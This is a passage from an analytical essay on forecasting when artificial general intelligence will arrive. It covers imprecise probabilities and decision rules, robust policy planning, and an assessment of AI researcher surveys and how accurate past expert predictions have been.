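A reader has good reason to depart from the pooled expert forecast if she knows something the experts didn't know when they answered, such as a year of later results. She should also adjust it if they answered a different question from hers. Small changes in wording can matter as much as the definition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence but 120 years for an apparently equivalent question about automating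 all jobs. A reader can't defer to both answers, so she has to use some of her own judgement.

A persuasive argument that she has just read is a weaker reason to disagree with the experts. They have probably heard it, and her being convinced adds only one more opinion, from someone who knows less than they do. Elga accepts that if 99 of your peers have assessed a question independently, their judgement should far outweigh yours. Experts on AGI are far from independent, so their numbers count for less, but as a lay reader she isn't their peer, so her own judgement should count for less too.

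She can check a departure from the experts' pooled forecast by working out how much evidence it implies. Moving from 40% to 10% divides the odds by six, so she is claiming that the experts have missed or misjudged evidence strong enough to shift the odds that far. Learning that most of a survey's respondents work for companies selling AI might justify part of such a move. A general feeling that experts exaggerate would not, unless she had also allowed for the ones who are too cautious.

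## Fifth view: decline to give a single probability

Pooling expert forecasts, starting from base rates and building a model all produce a single probability. Some people think no single probability is justified for a question like the arrival of AGI, and that the reader should learn to decide without one.

Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4 if AGI arrives by 2040 (all the figures for decisions in this section are illustrative). If the probability of AGI by then is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 4p, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 25%. The conservative updating rule gave a range of 20.5% to 33% to a forecaster who didn't know how many tests a laboratory had run. That range extends both above and below 25%, so it doesn't settle whether the government should take the precaution. A single figure of 27% would settle it,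 but the forecaster would have to justify choosing 27% over 23%.

### Evidence that supports only a range

Defenders of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion and updates it by conditionalisation, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents Joyce's argument that a single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Halpern made the same complaint about Davidson's forecast. Bayesians who use single numbers reply that the amount of evidence affects how far the probability moves when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, one more head moves someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses from 50% to 50.5%, but moves someone who has seen no tosses from 50%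 to 67%. This is a good reply, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer betting on a coin they have seen tossed many times over one they haven't.

Many people do have that preference. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single set of probabilities fits both, but both make sense for someone who thinks blue could have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and dislikes unknown odds. Skeptics answer that people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

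The statistician Peter Walley argued in 1991 that when information is scarce, even clever reasoning cannot reveal the most probable hypothesis. Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how one describes them. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI is between 10 and 50 years away and that research will proceed at a constant pace. If she treats every waiting time as equally likely, the chance of AGI within 14 years is 4/40, or 10%. She could just as well treat every pace as equally likely, from 2% to 10% of the total work per year. AGI within 14 years requires a pace above 7.1%, which has a 36% chance. A forecaster who uses imprecise probabilities can keep both priors and report a range of 10% to 36%.

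Ranges also arise when she doesn't know how two events are related. For any X and Y,

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y)).

If she gives 70% to companies building enough chips and 60% to researchers finding the right algorithms, the probability of both can be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which assumes they are independent. With ten conditions at 90% each, the probability of all ten can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

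In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich holds that reflection can't make up for missing information, so a probability may stay imprecise however long someone thinks about it. This differs from saying that a correct number exists but takes too long to calculate. Elga opposes the approach in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but quotes Isaac Levi, one of its founders, who wrote that a precise judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

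A person who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 can never learn, because whatever the evidence, some of those probabilities started low enough to remain near 0 and others high enough to remain near 1. Walley accepted this and suggested starting with a slightly narrower range. If she starts with 1% to 99%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 narrows her range to between 91% and nearly 100%. But a ratio of 5, which would be strong for evidence about AGI, narrows it only to between 5% and 99.8%.

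So to learn much from ordinary evidence, she has to exclude many probabilities at the start, and her limits may be as hard to defend as a single number. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) discuss a proposal to blur such limits by giving some members of the set more weight than others. The weights would turn the set back into a single probability. Grünwald and Halpern reply that some limits are sharp, as in the Monty Hall problem, where the host never opens the door with the car. AGI forecasters have few facts of that kind to base their limits on.

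### Choosing without a single number

Suppose the government could also take a half-measure, which costs 0.51 and prevents half the loss. The table gives the expected losses at each end of the range. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Expected loss at 20.5% | Expected loss at 33% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precaution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
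| Half-measure | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.32 |

The main rules for deciding with a set of probabilities all give different answers here.

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Minimax: make the worst expected loss as small as possible | Full precaution |
| Optimism: make the best expected loss as small as possible | Nothing |
| Minimax regret: make the largest regret as small as possible | Half-measure |
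| Levi's rule: take any option that is best at some probability in the range | Full precaution or nothing |
| Walley's rule: take any option unless one alternative beats it at every probability in the range | Any of the three |

The half-measure is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better when the probability is below 25.5% and the full precaution is better when it is above 24.5%. Levi's rule therefore excludes the half-measure, while minimax regret favors it because it is never much worse than the best option. Minimax would choose the full precaution even if the range were 0% to 33%, because it depends only on the worst case.

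Levi's and Walley's rules leave the government undecided rather than indifferent. If it were indifferent, a small discount on either option would settle the choice. Here the only options are the full precaution and doing nothing, and cutting the precaution's price from 1 to 0.95 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 24%, which is still inside the range of probabilities. The price would have to fall below 0.82 before the rules favored the precaution.

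Defenders of imprecise probability think this indecision accurately reflects what the evidence supports. But the government still has to act, and to get a definite answer it has to choose a decision rule. Its decision then depends on its attitude to bad outcomes instead of on a single disputed probability. This is an improvement if officials can defend that attitude in public more easily than they could defend the probability.

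### Numbers that governments can't justify

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) focus mainly on whether officials can publicly defend estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom based on numbers that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to researchers making such estimates or to companies using them.

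They consider three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. *Induction* works for car insurers because many similar drivers have had accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. *Deduction* needs a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's *judgement*, and forecasters differ on this risk by a factor of 100 or more.

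A good track record on other questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. She could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 with hardly any effect on her score. With a floor of ε, her average Brier penalty increases by roughly ε³, which is one millionth here. Chance gives a single score a variance of about 0.1, so an average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). To detect the difference between the forecasters, this has to be well below one millionth, which requires around a trillion forecasts. A logarithmic score would still require about a hundred million.

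Only part of this argument applies to AGI by 2040. A probability of 20% or 30% is not a tiny risk, so the calculation about track records doesn't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestone is clear and matters in practice. They complain that, to make AGI precise, forecasters often define it by something like exam results, which are little evidence of whether AI will replace workers. Their points about induction and deduction do apply, because Davidson's reference classes were only loosely similar to AGI, and comparisons between computers and the brain rest on much shakier assumptions than asteroid forecasts do.

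A reader commented that uncertainty also weakens the essay's case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is also a confident claim about an uncertain future. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. This is another decision rule, under which the government does nothing unless someone can show that p is above 25%. It may be a good political principle, but it isn't evidence that p is low, and people who would suffer the loss of 4 could reasonably object to it.

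They present their objection as empirical, so better evidence could in theory overcome it. In the meantime they want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Planning for many futures

People in other fields also have to find policies of that sort. The philosopher Seamus Bradley gives the example of flood defenses, which engineers have to design before anyone knows how often floods will come.

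Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described robust decision making, a method for such problems, in a 2003 book for RAND. Analysts begin with several plans and no agreed forecast. They use computer models to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for conditions shared by the futures where it fails. They revise the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to prepare for drought.

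A small example with three AGI policies shows the idea. The entries are total costs, and a policy counts as acceptable in a given future if it costs at most 2 more than the best policy for that future.

| Plan | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | No AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear signs | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Train staff and test systems now, tighten rules if needed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Impose strict rules now | 5 | 5 | 5 |

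Only the second plan is acceptable in every column. Suppose the analysts then find that it fails if AGI arrives in 2028, before the staff are ready, and that it would then cost 9, compared with 5 for strict rules. Let q be the probability that AGI arrives in 2028. Strict rules cost 4 less than the second plan if it does and 2 to 4 more if it doesn't, so they are worth imposing only if q is above a threshold between 33% and 50%. Officials who are confident that q is below 33% can adopt the second plan without agreeing on a more precise probability.

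Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to AGI, though without simulations. They recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and forums for international cooperation would be useful whenever AGI arrives, but adopting strict safety rules now makes sense only if it is near. They would tie security measures to what AI systems have been shown to do, and tie help for workers to visible changes in employment. Governments would still need to set up retraining and unemployment insurance years in advance.

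They also suggest deciding beforehand which events should prompt a review, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. But they doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses, because AI has already passed professional exams and other striking milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

Robust planning still requires judgements of probability. Almost any plan would fail in some possible future, so analysts have to leave out the futures they consider too improbable. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that fear of unlikely disasters could justify almost any amount of spending. They also admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, much of the preparation they recommend won't be ready.

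### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

All these methods work with futures that someone has listed. Finding the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E by conditionalisation requires a prior probability for "H and E". A forecaster who has never thought of H has no such prior, so conditionalisation alone cannot lead her to H, whatever the evidence. Giving H a prior of zero would not help, because conditionalisation would keep it at zero.

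She can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", so that she doesn't treat the list as complete. As an earlier example showed, reserving 10% for it can leave her with a range as wide as 25% to 49%. Ignorance about the catch-all is one of the better reasons for stating a range.

The catch-all also doesn't settle how she should revise her probabilities when she thinks of the missing hypothesis. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. It lowers the probabilities of the old hypotheses by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to one route to AGI and 25% to another, then learns of a third and gives it 20%. The first two fall to 60% and 20%, and the first remains three times as probable as the second. The rule doesn't determine how much probability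 the new hypothesis should get.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you. An affair should then seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the friendship can now explain what you saw.

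The leaked test questions are a similar case. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2040 a 20% probability, and never considered leaks, raised it to 56% when a system passed the test. Suppose she now realises that the questions could have leaked and gives this a prior probability of 25%. Keeping the old likelihood ratio would leave her at 56%, but redoing the update gives 33%, because a system with leaked questions is as likely to pass if AGI is far off as if it is near. The old ratio is still right for the cases without a leak, which were the only ones she originally considered. A forecaster who thinks of a new hypothesis should therefore reassess her old evidence, which Bayes' rule doesn't require if her original list of hypotheses was complete.

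Steele and Stefánsson add that people can learn which situations tend to surprise them. Experienced forecasters failed to foresee large language models, so any list of routes to AGI made today probably has gaps too. This is a reason to give the catch-all more probability, though it gives little idea of how much more.

### When learning widens the range

One would expect evidence to narrow a range, but it can do the opposite. Philosophers call this dilation. Grünwald and Halpern take a simple example from Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way at all. Let r be the unknown chance that the second toss matches the first. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is

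½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. If the first toss lands heads, the probability becomes r, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − r, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. A precise 50% is certain to turn into complete ignorance.

Something similar could easily happen with AGI. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance hears that a government has taken over a leading laboratory. If she thinks this news could be anywhere from half as likely to twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as it would be otherwise, her 20% becomes a range of 11% to 33%.

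The philosopher Roger White objects that if a person knows she will have a certain opinion tomorrow, whatever she learns, she should have it today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the wide ranges after heads and after tails only look the same. A committee member who thinks r is 0.9 moves to 90% after heads and 10% after tails, and the average of the two is still 50%. No member expects to change his mind in a particular direction, so none is reasoning badly.

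Dilation leads to worse decisions when combined with minimax. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an event has a probability of 2/3, and a person loses 1 if she predicts it wrongly. Before predicting, she sees a signal whose connection with the event is completely unknown. Her best plan before seeing the signal is to ignore it and predict that the event will happen, with an expected loss of 1/3. Once she sees it, the event could have any probability from 0 to 1, and the minimax choice is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2, so she would rather not see the signal even though it is free.

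Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain the change of plan by imagining an opponent who picks the worst probability in the set. The original plan is right both before and after the signal if he picks before it appears, but tossing a coin is right if he picks after seeing it. The connection between test scores and AGI doesn't change in response to the score a forecaster has just read, so she should usually keep to the plan she made beforehand rather than apply minimax afresh to each piece of news.

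### Do her choices imply a number anyway?

A government that declines the precaution acts as if the probability were below 25%, whatever its officials say. A defender could reply that a single choice reveals little, since someone who can't rank two options may just pick one. A series of choices is harder to explain this way. Suppose one ministry spends 1 to prevent a loss of 3.3 from AGI by 2040, which makes sense if the probability is above 30%. Another refuses to spend 1 to prevent a loss of 4.5, which makes sense if the probability is below 22%. Levi's rule allows each decision on its own, since both figures lie between 20.5% and 33%. But the government could have prevented a larger loss for the same money by reversing both decisions.

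Elga makes the same point with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Someone who takes both is certain to gain 5. For any single probability of heads, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value, the first if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. A person whose range runs from 0 to 1 may refuse the first and then the second, and so turn down a certain gain.

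Elga concluded that no good decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this. Other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged it in a correction to his paper, though that rule has odd consequences in other cases. The ministries could avoid their mistake by making both decisions together, or by agreeing on a working figure for the year. A working figure is in practice a single probability, but officials can use it without claiming that the evidence singles it out.

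Ranges are also harder to score. Brier's method gives a forecaster no reason to misstate a single probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no score for imprecise probabilities always makes stating her true range her uniquely best policy. A forecaster who says "between 5% and 90%" will rarely look wrong, but if AGI arrives by 2040, her range will have done little to help readers prepare for it.

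The best evidence for precise numbers comes from geopolitics. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 forecasts from a large tournament, rounded them into broad categories, such as those that American intelligence analysts express in words like "unlikely", and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information. The questions with the shortest horizons did not account for the loss. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, and the forecasters could learn from the results. Whether the difference between a 23% and a 27% chance of AGI by 2040 carries any information depends on how well people forecast AI.

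## How much AI experts' forecasts have been worth

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide how much to trust the forecasts of AI researchers, who know more about the technology than other forecasters do. If those forecasts are reliable, a reader has little need for base rates or models of her own. If they are close to guesses, pooling hundreds of them helps little, and she has more reason to state a range.

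### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which went to authors from six conferences and journals, with an offer of $50 each. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results of the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

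Each researcher gives three dates and a probability for each, such as the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The table shows the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey date | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
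| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI experts' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. AI Impacts published the answers from the fourth round of its survey more than 18 months after collecting them. The answers come from the 1,580 people who remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

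Older surveys were smaller and used other definitions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a poll that Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972, in which most people thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Müller and Bostrom's survey used the looser sense of HLMI and got a median of 2040 from 170 replies, more than 40% of which came from groups with a special interest in AGI. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, two groups of experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave a median of 2039.

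### Tasks, occupations and other changes of wording

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. HLMI is about every task, while full automation of labor means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told researchers to consider what is feasible and ignore whether companies would adopt it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI seems to imply full automation of labor, which should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any given date. Yet in 2023 researchers put full automation of labor 69 years later than HLMI.

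AI Impacts also asks for dates in two ways. Half the researchers name a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half name a probability for each of three years. In 2023, those who named years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

A small change in a forecast's probabilities can move its median by many years, so comparing odds is fairer than comparing dates. Suppose each average forecast amounts to a constant chance per year that adds up to 50% by the stated date. This assumption is rough, but it also reproduces, to within a year or so, the dates by which researchers saw a 10% chance. With it, we can calculate each forecast's probability for 2047.

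| Comparison | Probability by 2047 | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in the 2022 and 2023 surveys | 37% and 50% | 1.7 |
| HLMI in 2023, from people who named probabilities and people who named years | 39% and 62% | 2.6 |
| All occupations and all tasks, in 2023 | 16% and 50% | 5.1 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 would justify that change, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those fourteen months, so the revision seems reasonable, though some critics take it as a sign that researchers were guessing. Changes in the wording of the survey questions affected the odds more than all the news of that period did, which is more worrying.

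Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between tasks and occupations. They told researchers to assume no major disruption to science only when asking about HLMI, but this can't explain much of the gap. For it to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to give at least a two-thirds chance of such a disruption before 2047. The survey asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before asking about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some researchers may also have forecast when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

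The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds a third way of estimating the date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same pace, the median area will reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, although the 19-year and 24-year figures come from the same people.

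In 2023, 196 researchers also broke the laws of probability within a single answer by saying that an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the graduates first saw examples of low-probability events.

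Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers also requires judgement. In a 2018 survey, for example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when there would be an even chance that a single, broadly capable type of AI could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer was 50 years away, but the mean was 106 years, because a few people named very distant dates.

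### The researchers who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses didn't answer the survey. A reader can ignore them only if a researcher's chance of replying didn't depend on their forecast. Suppose half of those who replied expect HLMI before 2047, and researchers who expect it by then were twice as likely to reply as the others. Then only a third of all the invited researchers expect it before 2047.

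AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the charge that researchers worried about AI dominate the sample. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance when they saw what it was about. The 15% response rate is also normal. The median across 199 surveys in one review was 26%, but surveys with mailing lists this long typically get about 10%.

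AI Impacts also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers. Correcting for this would make the forecast slightly earlier. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply.

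These replies make it unlikely that worried researchers biased the results much. The best evidence is that respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. But this check covers only risk, and people with typical answers about risk could still give unusual ones about dates. Many respondents were also forecasting something they had hardly thought about, which may be why the wording affected them so much.

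The sample probably misses more researchers from frontier AI companies than it used to, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks this has left those researchers underrepresented in the fourth round.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel every month to track how its members' views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Portfolio reports that the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. Walsh found the opposite when he compared experts with readers of the poker article. Portfolio also reports that the median expert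 expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, also worded a forecast wrongly. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outperforming any human software engineer and doing years of research in days or weeks. But the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks that most of the panel almost certainly won't choose it. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected.

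In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

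The date for HLMI in AI Impacts' survey is eight years earlier than the panel's date for AGI. We would expect it to be later, because HLMI includes physical work and is therefore harder to achieve, and because AI Impacts asked more than a year earlier. The difference may be due to the two groups being different, or to the institute's question depending on what the panel will agree to call AGI. Another possible reason is that the institute asked about occupations, since questions about occupations also produced later dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

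Forecasts can also change a lot when the definition of AGI is easier to meet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about researchers in general.

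### Ninety-five old predictions

Nobody can yet score these surveys' forecasts of HLMI itself. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked instead at past predictions. They used a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year. They took the midpoint of a range, and when a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, they took that year. They did not adjust dates for AI somewhat below or above human level. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after they were written. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

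The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. AI Impacts later found that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person supported their prediction, for example by appealing to their own authority. They accepted the correction. When AI Impacts grouped people by profession, researchers who worked specifically on AGI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. This difference doesn't show which group to believe.

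Recording each prediction as a single year also loses information. Someone who writes that machines will match people "by 2030" might think 2020 more likely, while someone who writes "not before 2030" might expect 2060. People who publish a date unprompted may also expect AGI sooner than those who don't, since a writer who expects it in two hundred years has little reason to announce it.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. AGI has not arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was too early, and no prediction can yet be shown to have been too late. We would see the same pattern if half of all researchers were too optimistic and half too pessimistic. Most of Michie's audience said in 1972 that AGI would take 50 years or more, and they have not been proved wrong.

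### Checking the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 milestones short of HLMI, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning at poker. The blogger Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and was amazed at how good they were. He counted six milestones that came before the experts' median date and six that came after it. The experts had expected a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that AI first managed one that year. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had not been reached by the date the experts were 90% confident it would be.

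Sorting his table by date gives a less flattering picture.

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Reached when Alexander wrote | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 11 | 5 | Two on time, three up to a year late |
| After 2023 | 21 | 6 | All four or five years early |

If the median dates were well calibrated, about half of the eleven milestones in the first row should have come by their dates, but only two did. If each milestone independently had an even chance of coming by its date, two or fewer would do so about 3% of the time. The milestones aren't independent, so this exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Still, researchers seem to have been too optimistic about the milestones they thought were close and too pessimistic about several they thought were further off. These errors roughly cancelled in Alexander's count.

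The grades are open to dispute. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey counts AI as having matched people at transcribing speech and turned a video into a view from a new angle, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. He also lists beating the best human Atari players as not achieved. However, AI Impacts' milestone was beating professional game testers, and DeepMind reported in 2020 that its Agent57 system had beaten a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known set. A different grader could therefore have taken two milestones off the list of early ones and added another.

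Alexander thought much less of the 2022 round. He counted nine milestones that came earlier than researchers expected and none that came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Three had already happened when AI Impacts asked about them, including an AI's victory over professional poker players in 2019, which researchers predicted for 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey ended, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

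His count of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look more biased than they were. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he graded them. ChatGPT's five milestones are also closely related, so counting them as five separate failures repeats the mistake of counting one report five times. Researchers still made one large and serious error, which was to see little chance that AI would soon answer open-ended questions well, shortly before OpenAI released a system that did.

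Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number that sounds right. He cites a joke known as Platt's law, that AI is always thirty years away. A forecaster who says "six years" for any problem that seems hard but solvable will look brilliant when the answer is six years and foolish when it is three months. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved by three years. A forecaster with a fixed date in mind would not have moved it, and one who always said "six years" would have moved it by six years.

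HLMI did not follow this pattern, since the expected wait for it more than halved in eight years. But the researchers' forecasts are hard to reconcile with one another. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the milestones across the surveys and found that the forecast dates for 15 had moved later since 2016, while the date for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, had moved earlier.

Later results in mathematics have been closer to the 2022 forecasts than to the 2016 ones. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates, in 2051. Those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. By that result, the 2016 forecast was about 25 years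 too late and the 2022 forecast about two. AI systems have also begun to prove new theorems. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems good enough for a top journal by 2066 in the 2016 survey and by 2037 in the 2022 one, but someone still has to judge which of the new results meet that standard.

### Experts in other fields

Grace and colleagues warn that people who know a subject well often forecast it badly, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, for example, that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same.

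On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Events that experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. The best forecasters drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, while those who explained everything with one big theory did worst. An AI researcher who is certain that larger models will be enough for general AI, or that they never will be, may have the same weakness.

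Most of those forecasts covered only a few years. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023) studied longer ones in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined as the horizon lengthened, and it fell faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

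The result for nuclear weapons is some evidence that expertise can help with forecasts over decades. Specialists may have done better because a weapons program takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can sometimes detect. Test scores and data centers might give similar warning of AGI, but if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, experts may have no more warning than anyone else.

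The questions were easier to forecast than AGI. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon or a border is, and the researchers could score each forecaster on many countries. Forecasters could also do well by expecting little to change, because countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders. But an AI researcher who expected little to change in the summer of 2022 would not have predicted ChatGPT.

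### Can a reader correct for the experts' errors?

AI experts' forecasts have missed in both directions, so their record doesn't support a fixed correction, such as adding ten years to every date. In 2016 they were too optimistic about milestones they thought were close, and roughly 25 years too pessimistic about the Putnam competition. In 2022 they were too pessimistic about language.

She also can't assume that such errors will cancel for HLMI, because HLMI requires every task and so its date depends on the last one. Suppose it needs only two more abilities, and researchers expect both in 2040. If one arrives five years early and the other five years late, the researchers were right on average, but HLMI arrives in 2045. If they badly misjudge even one task, HLMI could arrive decades later than they expect.

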